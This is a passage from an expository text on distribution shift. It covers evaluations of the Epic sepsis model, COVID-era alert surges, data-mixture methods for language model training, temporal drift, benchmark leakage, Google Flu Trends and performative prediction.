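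The development test may also have been too easy. A sepsis warning is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis, but the model continues to produce scores afterwards. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of including those later scores, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020. They kept the model, hospital and definition of sepsis the same and changed only which scores they included in the evaluation.

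| Scores that count | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so an order for them can raise its score. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that such data may reflect a clinician's suspicion. In that case, the sepsis model detects a decision that staff have already made, as does the model that detects a chest tube.

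Early prediction is also harder for any model because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they excluded predictions made after treatment began. The Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47.

The choice of scores can therefore change the AUC by 0.25 without any shift in the data, which is more than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Differences between the patients may still have contributed to that gap. Isolating their effect would require testing the model at the three original health systems with Michigan's definition and timing.

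### What changed when COVID-19 arrived

The pandemic changed hospital populations within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the sepsis model's alerts before and after the first COVID-19 case.

| Week, counted from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
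| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but cancellations alone can't explain the increase in alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the other 6,634 patients would have produced the same 953 alerts a day, a rate of 14%. The additional 410 daily alerts must reflect new or sicker patients. Michigan Medicine switched off the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many.

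We can't tell from the alert counts whether the model had become less accurate. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which it ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as those without it, despite a large difference in alerts. This is possible because the AUC, a measure of this ranking, depends only on the order of the scores. If everyone's score rises by three points, the AUC stays the same, but many more patients pass a fixed threshold of 6. The AUC at Michigan also changed little, from 0.63 in the 2018–2019 data to 0.62 in the data that ran to the end of 2020. The two samples overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the model ranked patients about as well during the pandemic as before it.

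Even correct alerts may have become less useful. Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, but COVID-19 is viral.

Gradual change is harder to separate from other causes. By the time of the 2021 evaluation, the data used to build the model were at least three years old, but the hospital and the definition of sepsis were also different, so the study can't show how much accuracy the model lost because of the data's age alone.

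### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can fine-tune it on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed its use at four US health systems across 227,091 encounters and 7,401 cases of sepsis. They counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis.

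| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before any sign of clinical suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the results broadly agree with Epic's own tests, where AUCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. The original version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The new model also does well before clinicians show any sign of suspecting sepsis, unlike the original in Kamran's study.

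For these figures, the study followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. All four systems had also fine-tuned the model, so the study can't show how well it would do in a hospital that installs it unchanged, or how much of the improvement came from local data.

All four sites used the same definition and timing, so neither explains the 0.10 difference in AUC between Michigan and MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues attribute much of the variation to differences between the sites' patients. The model did better at sites where more sepsis began outside the hospital, and worse at the two specialist centres, whose patients had longer stays and more complicated illnesses. Local fine-tuning and the excluded cases may also account for some of the difference.

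In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 31,951 hospitalisations. Its AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The higher figure suits a decision staff make once per stay, such as putting a patient on a watchlist, while the lower one is closer to what a nurse needs to know when looking at the current score. In the four-system study, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours.

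### Validation, monitoring and recalibration

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model's original version in two county emergency departments. Like the 2026 four-system study, it recommends that hospitals validate the model on their own patients. The precision of such a test depends mainly on the number of cases. With Indiana's 39 cases of pneumonia, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled detector's AUC ran from 0.745 to 0.885. MetroHealth had 1,850 cases of sepsis and an interval only 0.01 wide, but it needed a year of data and more than 100,000 encounters. A small hospital may not collect enough cases to notice a moderate drop in performance before its patients or procedures change again.

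Monitoring can begin sooner if it doesn't depend on diagnoses. A hospital can count its alerts every day, and a simple chart of those counts would have shown the pandemic's effect within two or three weeks. But daily counts don't show which alerts were correct and can miss a concept shift, so the hospital also has to compare the model's scores with patients' later diagnoses.

If the model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are wrong, an engineer can recalibrate it. Under pure label shift, the correction follows from Bayes' rule:

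new odds for a patient = old odds · (odds of disease at the new hospital / odds of disease at the old one)

Suppose a detector trained at Mount Sinai gives an X-ray a 50% probability of pneumonia, which is odds of 1. The overall odds of pneumonia are 0.342/0.658, or 0.52, at Mount Sinai and 0.012/0.988, or 0.012, at NIH. If only the disease rate differs between the hospitals, the same X-ray at NIH should have odds of about 0.023, which is a probability of 2.3%. If more has changed, an engineer can use labelled local patients to fit a curve from the detector's scores to observed pneumonia rates.

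Recalibration of this kind keeps patients in the same order, so it can't improve the AUC. The Mount Sinai detector would still have an AUC of 0.717 at NIH. To improve the ranking, the engineer has to retrain or fine-tune the model on suitable data, then check whether it relies on local shortcuts such as Mount Sinai's scanners. An update also helps only the hospitals that install it. In August 2025, three years after the new sepsis model came out, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using the original.

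### Change control plans

Updating a model also creates a regulatory problem, because the version in use is no longer the one the regulator reviewed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices include a predetermined change control plan in their application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

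In the description for a hypothetical pneumonia detector, the manufacturer might state that it will retrain the detector every year on X-rays from newly added hospitals and scanners. The protocol might require a test on hospitals that supplied no training data, a minimum AUC at each one, and a procedure for returning to the previous version. The impact assessment might cover the risk that the detector improves on new scanners but gets worse on old ones, and explain how the tests would catch this.

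Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised such plans in all three of its main routes to market, and that every change must follow the authorised plan and stay within the device's intended use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers modifications that still require a new submission.

A plan of this kind allows for Q to become different from P, but it assumes that the manufacturer can predict what kinds of update the device will need and how to test them. That is realistic for a new scanner or a gradual change in patients. In the first weeks of a pandemic, a manufacturer may have neither a suitable modification in its plan nor enough labelled cases to test one, so the hospital may have to switch off the alerts, as Michigan Medicine did.

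## Language models trained on text from many sources and years

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its developers choose most of the training distribution by collecting web pages, computer code, books and scientific papers from many years and deciding how much of each to use. They then shuffle the texts, so a forum post from 2009 may come just before a physics paper from 2021.

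### One distribution made from many

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, describe the training distribution as a weighted sum of k sources:

P = α₁D₁ + α₂D₂ + … + αₖDₖ

Each D is the text from one source, and the weights α add up to 1. To draw an example, a program picks a source with probability equal to its weight, then picks a random text from it. In the Pile, a public collection with 22 sources, the default weights include 11.2% for one set of web pages, 9.2% for English Wikipedia and 4.3% for code from GitHub.

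Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of a few hundred texts. Because the texts are shuffled, each batch is close to a random sample from P, and the adjustments on average reduce the loss on the whole mixture. Shuffling also removes the texts' chronological order, so P stays fixed during training even if the language changed a great deal over the period, but Q can still differ from P.

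Any guarantee then applies to the mixture, and a low average can hide a high risk on one source, as with the zoo and savannah animals. Suppose 90% of the training text is ordinary prose and 10% is code, and the model's error rate is 1% on prose and 41% on code. Its average error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41%, or 5%. For a company that uses the model equally for both, the average error is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 41%, or 21%. The error measured on a test set with the same 90/10 mixture would still be 5%, however large the test set was.

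### Minimising the loss on the worst source

If Q is an unknown mixture of the same sources, the risk under Q is a weighted average of the risks on each source, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A developer can limit the risk under every such mixture by minimising that highest risk. A model with an 8% error on both prose and code would have an 8% error on any mixture of the two, though it would do worse than the model above on the training mixture.

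This method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a version that works for large neural networks. It repeats three steps:

1. Measure the model's current loss on each group of examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
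3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss.

The update resembles the weighted vote over forecasters, except that here a group gains weight when the model does badly on it.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with a misleading clue. In Waterbirds, the clue is the background. In a task of recognising blond hair in celebrity photos, it is gender. In a sentence-comparison task, it is the presence of words such as "never", which often signal a contradiction. Each group combines one label with one value of the clue.

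| Task | Ordinary training: average accuracy | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO with early stopping: average accuracy | Group DRO with early stopping: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Comparing sentences | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO needed early stopping, ending training before the network fits every example, or another strong restriction. A large network trained for long enough has almost no loss on any training example, including those in the worst group, so the group weights no longer make much difference. Without either restriction, group DRO scored 41.1% on the worst group in the hair-colour task, the same as ordinary training.

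The method also requires a group label for every training example, and it covers only mixtures of the groups the developer has defined.

### DoReMi and excess loss

Raw loss is a poor measure of where a language model needs more training. Some sources are harder to predict than others, so group DRO might put most of the weight on text that is close to random. Xie and colleagues therefore used the excess loss, which is a model's loss on a text minus a reference model's loss on the same text. It is high when the reference model's low loss indicates that the text is learnable but the current model hasn't yet learned it.

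Their method, DoReMi, has three stages:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on the excess loss, and record the average weight of each source over the whole run.
3. Train the large model in the ordinary way on a mixture with those average weights.

Suppose two sources start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.1 and 0.5. With DoReMi's step size of η = 1, the update multiplies the weights by 1.11 and 1.65. After rescaling, the weights are about 40% and 60%.

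Xie and colleagues used proxy and reference models with 280 million parameters to choose the source weights for training a model with 8 billion. On the Pile, the weight of web pages rose from 11.2% to 60.6%, and that of PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical papers, fell from 10.7% to 0.5%. The large model predicted all 22 sources better than one trained on the default mixture, including the sources that had lost weight. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher, and it reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computing as training the large one.

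The model improved even on sources it saw less of. To explain this, Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text needs few examples, that almost random text offers little to learn, and that training on the sources in between also improves the model on the rest.

The worst-case guarantee doesn't apply to the large model, though. Group DRO is used only to train the proxy, which DoReMi discards, while the large model minimises an ordinary average over a new fixed mixture. The weights also depend on the proxy's size. A proxy with a billion parameters gave the largest increase in weight to a different set of web pages than the smaller proxy did, and it predicted all 22 sources worse than an ordinary model of its size. Its weights still improved the 8-billion-parameter model, but less than the smaller proxy's weights did.

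### The number of examples needed for several distributions

Multi-distribution learning formalizes the same worst-source goal. The learner can draw examples from k distributions and has to find a rule whose worst risk across them is within e of the best that any rule in its class can achieve. With noisy labels and a class of VC dimension d, learning one distribution takes on the order of d/e² examples. Learning k distributions separately would take about k times as many.

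In 2023, Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, posed the exact number as an open problem. Two papers answered it that December. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner needs

(d + k)/e²

examples in total, which matches the known lower limit. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reached nearly the same figure with a different algorithm.

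With d = 1,000, k = 22, e = 0.05 and constants ignored as well, learning one distribution takes 400,000 examples and learning all 22 together takes 408,800. Learning them separately would take 8.8 million. These figures are useful only for comparison, because the constants in Zhang and colleagues' algorithm would multiply them by more than ten million.

The algorithm treats learning as a game between a learner and an opponent who chooses the mixture:

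1. Give every source an equal weight.
2. Find the rule with the lowest weighted empirical risk on the examples collected so far.
3. Draw a few new examples from each source to estimate this rule's risk there, and raise the weights of the sources on which it does badly.
4. If a source's weight has doubled since the last collection, collect more training examples from it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds of order (ln k)/e², then return one of the rules at random.

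The number of training examples collected from a source is proportional to the highest weight that source reaches. If each of the 22 sources reached a weight near 1 at a different time, the total would be about 22 times as large as for one source. Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights change too slowly for this to happen within the available rounds. The sources' highest weights add up to no more than a logarithmic factor.

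The saving requires a learner that can request more examples from any source during training and return a randomised rule. Zhang and colleagues proved that a learner that must choose a single fixed rule from the class may need about dk/e² examples, which is again 8.8 million here. Like a regret bound, the guarantee is relative, so the risk can still be high if no rule in the class suits both prose and code.

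### Choosing mixtures by experiment in 2025 and 2026

Many developers now choose a data mixture by training small models on many different mixtures and fitting a regression that predicts performance from the mixture weights. They then train the large model on the mixture with the best predicted performance. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using this approach to set the proportions of sources, web page topics, and programming languages in the training data for a family of openly released models.

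*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes the main experiment behind RegMix, an influential version of the method. The experiment used 17 sources from the Pile and 512 proxy models, each with a million parameters and trained on a billion tokens. It tested whether the regression ranked new mixtures correctly for models of up to a billion parameters. A correct ranking is enough for a developer who only wants the best mixture, even if the predicted losses are wrong.

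Proxies this small may not be reliable. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the resulting rankings of the mixtures. The rank correlation was 0.73 for proxies with a million parameters and above 0.89 for those with at least 15 million. The number of proxies needed grew in proportion to the number of sources. Their method trains three for each source plus three more, or 75 for 24 sources.

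Developers also add and revise sources while they work. Chen and colleagues simulated five rounds of these changes, ending with 64 sources. To save computation, they kept the relative weights of the unaffected sources and recalculated only the rest. This required 74% fewer proxy models than recalculating every weight after each change. The resulting billion-parameter model did 11.6% better on its test tasks than one trained on each source in proportion to its size. A variant that recalculated slightly more weights did 12.0% better than the same baseline.

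Unlike DoReMi, Chen and colleagues' method minimises the average loss on 52 tasks in mathematics, coding and question answering, so the tasks stand in for Q. The chosen mixture may be poor for other uses, such as legal drafting. Xie and colleagues had avoided tuning on tasks partly because of this risk of overfitting.

Two other proposals change how the search works. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) imitates training on a mixture by averaging the parameters of separately trained models, so trying another mixture requires no further training. *RegMix-D* (2026) changes the weights on a schedule during training, so P is no longer fixed even by construction. Its comparisons use one training run per mixture, so they can't show how much of a difference is due to chance. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes all searches with small models as approximations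 that give up some performance to reduce computation.

### Text written after training

Training data can't include text that hasn't been written yet, however its sources are weighted. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse language models predict text written after their training data. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and a control model on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on predicting the same 24,000 new documents from those two years.

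The measure was perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Test documents | Control model | Model trained up to 2017 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| Larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

A developer using the usual random split would get the control model's score, which is too optimistic here for the same reason as with the shuffled year of mail. The difference grew with every month after the training data ended.

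The older model's predictions worsened most for names, numbers, politics and sport. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. The older model's perplexity on these words was about 110 overall, but 695 at their first appearance in a document. It fell to 76 at the second appearance if the first was still within the text the model could refer back to, because the model could then copy the word.

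This ability to copy explains why accuracy on some tasks hardly drops as the training data ages. Models that had to name government officials in 2019 from memory were less accurate the older their training data was. But when the question came with a news article containing the answer, a model trained on data up to the end of 2008 did as well on questions from 2009 as a model whose data ran a year later.

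A model with 60% more parameters had a lower perplexity but went out of date just as fast. By late 2019, a smaller model trained on recent data was better than the larger model trained on older data. These models had under half a billion parameters, far fewer than current ones, so the exact percentages no longer apply.

Lazaridou and colleagues also kept training the older model on each new document after it had predicted that document. On scientific abstracts, this lowered perplexity from 23.07 to 20.98, slightly better than the control model's. On the first news collection, perplexity fell only from 22.45 to 22.17. The updated models became worse at predicting older text.

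### Why training in order causes forgetting

A model with one parameter shows how this forgetting happens. Suppose the best value of the parameter is 0 for old text and 1 for new text, and that each training step moves it 1% of the way towards the best value for the current text. After long training on old text, the parameter is at 0. Another 500 steps, computed only from the loss on new text, reduce its distance from 1 to 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, of the original distance, so the old text has almost no remaining effect on the parameter.

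If old and new text arrive in random order and equal amounts, the parameter settles near 0.5 instead. A developer can get a similar effect during an update by mixing old examples into the new data, a method called replay. With 20% old text, the parameter settles near 0.8. Real networks have billions of parameters and can often fit both old and new text, but only if training continues to reward correct predictions on both.

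Jain and Shenoy (2024), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, describe training on a shuffled pool as giving every year equal weight, and training in order as reducing the weight exponentially with age. They trained a second network to set how quickly each example loses weight, since some subjects date faster than others. On 39 million photos from about ten years, this gave a relative improvement in accuracy of up to 15% over other robust methods. They also found that repeated training on a stored pool usually did much better than methods that learn only from the latest data.

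### Eleven years of monthly updates

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested updates and replay on a much larger scale, using 114 collections of web pages from Common Crawl dated May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first collection, then updated it on each later collection in turn. In the longer runs, each update used about 2.9 billion tokens.

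After each update, they tested the model on pages from every month. The table gives the average difference between the updated model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and that of a model trained from scratch in July 2024 on data from all months. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.1 means a perplexity about 10.5% higher.

| Method | Total training tokens | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
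|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Equal shares of every month so far | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Half new, half old | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half new, half old, with smaller steps over time | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retrained from scratch about every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

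Training only on new data gave the best results for the current month but caused the most forgetting. Giving every month an equal share prevented almost all forgetting, but by the last update the newest month made up less than 1% of the data. Keeping half of each update for new pages was a better compromise. Every method did badly on later months.

The best amount of replay depended on how fast a subject changes. Replay improved predictions of answers on a mathematics forum, where early web pages were the most useful. It worsened predictions for Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and for the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library that was released in 2016 and is newer than much of the replayed data.

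In the table, half-and-half replay with smaller steps does roughly as well as repeated retraining on earlier months and better on the current one, using 62% fewer tokens in total. But this comparison favours updating, because by July 2024 the updated model had been trained on 440 billion tokens and the last retrained model on only 220 billion. When Li and colleagues gave billion-parameter models the same 220 billion tokens, half-and-half replay had a difference of 0.028 on earlier months, against −0.003 for the retrained series.

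A smaller gap also remained on 22 standard tests of general ability. The best updated model scored 50.1 and the model retrained in July 2024 scored 50.6, although the updated model had seen twice as many tokens. Li and colleagues found no update method that beat retraining on every test. Updating is still attractive to developers who need a current model every month, because retraining that often would cost far more.

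### The dispute over held-out tests

Developers of generative models also disagree about whether to test on a held-out sample from the training distribution. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that the i.i.d. framework is "broken beyond repair" for evaluating these models. They accept that it worked well for ordinary classifiers, because every correlation in the training data reappears in an i.i.d. test set. But they think users of generative models care most about tasks new to the model, so test questions should deliberately differ from the training data. They add that each reply in a conversation depends on earlier ones, and that the range of possible texts is too large to check whether two distributions are the same.

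Sculley and colleagues are mainly concerned with leakage, which occurs when test questions or close copies of them end up in the training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems, but 30% of a benchmark's questions were in its training text and it answers all of those correctly. Its score is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60%, or 72%. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested had learned the contents of standard test datasets in detail. They would treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network.

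Sculley and his co-authors recommend competitions in which many teams face a new task at the same time. In one, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories had determined them. In another, the organisers freeze the submitted models for three months, then test them on software problems reported during that time. Sculley and his co-authors did this work at Kaggle, which runs such competitions, so they have an interest in recommending them, but leakage is a problem regardless of that interest.

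There is also a good case for keeping held-out tests, because a fixed public benchmark lets other researchers repeat a result, which a secret or one-time test doesn't. Sculley and colleagues concede that years of reuse did less harm than they had expected, citing the stable ranking of ImageNet classifiers on new photos. That evidence is weaker for language models, because the ImageNet classifiers hadn't trained on the test images. Private test sets keep some questions from leaking into training data, provided that the companies whose models are tested don't keep the questions.

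The i.i.d. framework can also be used in a weaker form that applies only to testing. To estimate a model's risk under Q, a tester needs independent examples from Q that played no part in training, even if Q differs from P. If a company draws 1,000 requests at random from its current users and grades a finished model's answers, there is at least a 95% chance that the score is within 4.3 percentage points of the model's true accuracy on such requests. This holds whatever the model was trained on. If requests within a conversation depend on each other, the tester can count each whole conversation as one example.

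A test of novel tasks doesn't estimate a success rate unless someone specifies the population from which the tasks come. A competition can show which of several models did best on one new problem, but not how often the winner will succeed on other new problems. The company's sample estimates a success rate, but only for the kinds of request its users were making when the company drew the sample.

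## Predictors that alter their own data, from Google Flu Trends to model-written text

Some predictors change their own data source, whereas in most of the cases so far the source changed for reasons unrelated to the model. A bank's forecast of who will default affects the interest rates that borrowers pay, and text from one language model can end up in the training data of the next. Google Flu Trends is a borderline case, because Google ran both the predictor and the search engine that supplied its data.

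### Fitting search queries to flu counts

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the level of flu in the US about two weeks before the official figures came out. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiles those figures from weekly reports by nearly 3,000 health care providers. The figures give the share of patient visits for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat.

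*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google counted weekly searches for each of 50 million common queries. A program picked the queries that had followed the official figures most closely, about 45 in the first version, and a linear model estimated the share of visits from their combined share of all searches. The model did about as well on a flu season held back for testing as on the seasons used for fitting, which Cook and colleagues took as a sign that it wasn't overfitted.

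This test was weaker than it looks, because the held-out season was another ordinary winter. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) objected that Google had searched 50 million queries for matches to only 1,152 data points. The main danger was seasonality, since chance alone would have given the best of 50 million unrelated queries a correlation of only about 0.16 if the data points had been independent. Flu follows the seasons, and the fitting period covered just four winters, so any query popular in winter looked like a good predictor. Lazer and colleagues call the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". The engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball by hand.

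### The errors of 2009 and 2011 to 2013

Swine flu reached the US in the spring of 2009, outside the usual flu season. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared the excess illness in the official figures with the excess Flu Trends reported at the time. Nationally, Flu Trends detected about 3% of the excess in the official figures.

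Cook and colleagues traced the failure to a change in what people searched for. Searches for bronchitis, pneumonia and other complications of flu had made up nearly half the search volume in the model, and people made fewer of them than expected from the number of flu cases. The query "symptoms of flu" still tracked the official figures. The change in searches was a concept shift, because the same search volume now corresponded to a different amount of illness. The target may have changed too, because people with mild symptoms were quicker to see a doctor in the first weeks of the pandemic.

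Google refitted the Flu Trends model in September 2009 with data from the pandemic. The new version used about 160 queries, most of which contained the word "flu". It did well at first, but from August 2011 to September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the week of 13 January 2013, it estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.56% of visits, while the CDC figure was 4.52%.

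Both versions of Google Flu Trends were less accurate in use than on the data used to fit them. Olson and colleagues found that R² fell from 0.91 to 0.64 for the original model and from 0.94 to 0.73 for its successor. They also warn against relying on correlation alone. In the 2012–13 season, R² was 0.90 because the estimates rose and fell with the official figures, but the model's estimate of total excess illness was 2.68 times too high.

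### Three explanations for the overestimates

Lazer and colleagues mainly blame Google's own changes to its search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Someone who asked a general question about flu might then click on a suggested search for flu treatments, and the model would count an extra search although nobody else had fallen ill. The long run of overestimates began in August 2011, two months after the first report, which fits this explanation. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, also rose and fell with the model's errors.

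This evidence is indirect. Google never published the model's queries, so Lazer and colleagues used a public tool to find searches that correlated with the model's estimates. They didn't test whether the suggestions caused the extra searches. Google could have tested this by withholding the suggestions from a random group of users.

Google's engineers instead blamed heavy news coverage in 2012–13, which they said led worried people to search for flu (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, *Google Disease Trends*). Nature's *When Google got flu wrong* (2013) reported the same suggestion from outside researchers. Publicity can affect searches. When the New York Times printed one of the model's queries in 2008, traffic on that query rose immediately. Google had a filter for such spikes, but the engineers had designed it for surges of a few days, not a whole season. The main problem with their explanation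 is that the model's estimate for the first week of 2012 was already about 65% too high, a year before the coverage they blamed (Lazer and colleagues, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, 2014).

Overfitting explains the 2009 failure better than the later ones. A model that has partly learned to detect winter should miss an outbreak in spring. It is less clear why overfitting would later make the estimates too high in 93% of weeks, because accidental correlations can push an estimate either way when they break down.

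Copeland and colleagues compared three versions of the model, which helps to separate these causes. Over five weeks around the peak of the 2012–13 season, the average overestimate was 4.6 percentage points for the model in use, 2.4 for the same model retrained on data from 2003 to 2012, and 0.8 for a version using Elastic Net, a regression method that gives each query its own weight and keeps the weights small. The improvement from retraining suggests that search behaviour had changed since 2009, whatever the reason. The further improvement from Elastic Net suggests that the original formula, which added the queries together, also contributed to the error. Both improvements may be overstated, because the engineers made these changes after seeing the model's errors that season. Google's changes to search are therefore a plausible cause of part of the error, but nobody has established how much.

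Even if Lazer and colleagues are right, the flu estimates didn't cause the changes they describe. Google changed its search engine to improve search, and the flu model became less accurate as a side effect. In a feedback loop, high estimates would lead to alarming news stories, which would prompt more searches and raise the estimates further. That may have happened, but these studies didn't measure it.

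### Adding recent official counts

The versions of Flu Trends that Lazer and colleagues studied didn't use the latest CDC data as an input, although it was only a week or two old. The team tested how adding it would have changed the estimates. The combined model in the table also uses Flu Trends' own recent errors, so it can correct for a run of overestimates. The table shows average errors in percentage points of doctor visits.

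| Period | Flu Trends alone | Older CDC figures and time of year | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 update | 0.486 | 0.311 | 0.232 |
| 2013–14, after the update | 0.211 | 0.233 | 0.085 |

Before the update, even three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate of current flu than Flu Trends did. The 2013–14 row covers only 30 weeks, and the combined model's advantage isn't statistically significant nationally, though it is across the ten regions.

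Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, thought earlier studies had been too harsh on the service. Those studies used final CDC figures, but some clinics report late, so the figures available at the time were only estimates. Kandula and Shaman corrected Flu Trends each week using only the data an official would have had. Outside the 2012–13 season, this cut its mean squared error by 44% to 0.215, compared with 0.301 for a forecast from the official figures alone. For 2012–13, the error fell from 5.753 to 0.617. The searches contained useful information, but the model needed regular feedback to convert them into a level of illness. Santillana and colleagues (2014) had gone further, with a model that reselected its queries every week as new CDC figures arrived. Google closed Flu Trends in 2015.

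### When each model creates its own distribution

A theory of predictors that do alter their data came from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. In the standard framework, Q is the same whichever model the engineer deploys. Here, each model θ brings about its own deployment distribution, Q(θ). A model's performative risk is its risk under the distribution that it causes. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

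- A model θ is *stable* if no other model has a lower risk under Q(θ). Retraining on the data it generates would return the same model.
- A model is *optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the distribution that it causes itself.

A small example, adapted from one in the paper, shows the difference. A lender has two equally large groups of borrowers. It predicts that a borrower will pay late with probability 0.5 + θ in group A and 0.5 − θ in group B, and it charges borrowers more if their predicted risk is higher. Higher charges make late payment more likely, so the true probabilities also depend on θ. They are 0.5 + (0.2 + 0.2θ) in group A and 0.5 − (0.2 + 0.2θ) in group B. The lender scores its predictions by squared error.

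At a stable point, the predictions match the probabilities that they cause:

θ = 0.2 + 0.2θ, so θ = 0.25

The lender predicts that 75% of group A will pay late, and 75% do.

To find the optimum, we also have to count the effect of θ on the outcomes. If the true probability is p and the prediction is f, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². Substituting for p and f gives the same result for both groups:

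performative risk = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

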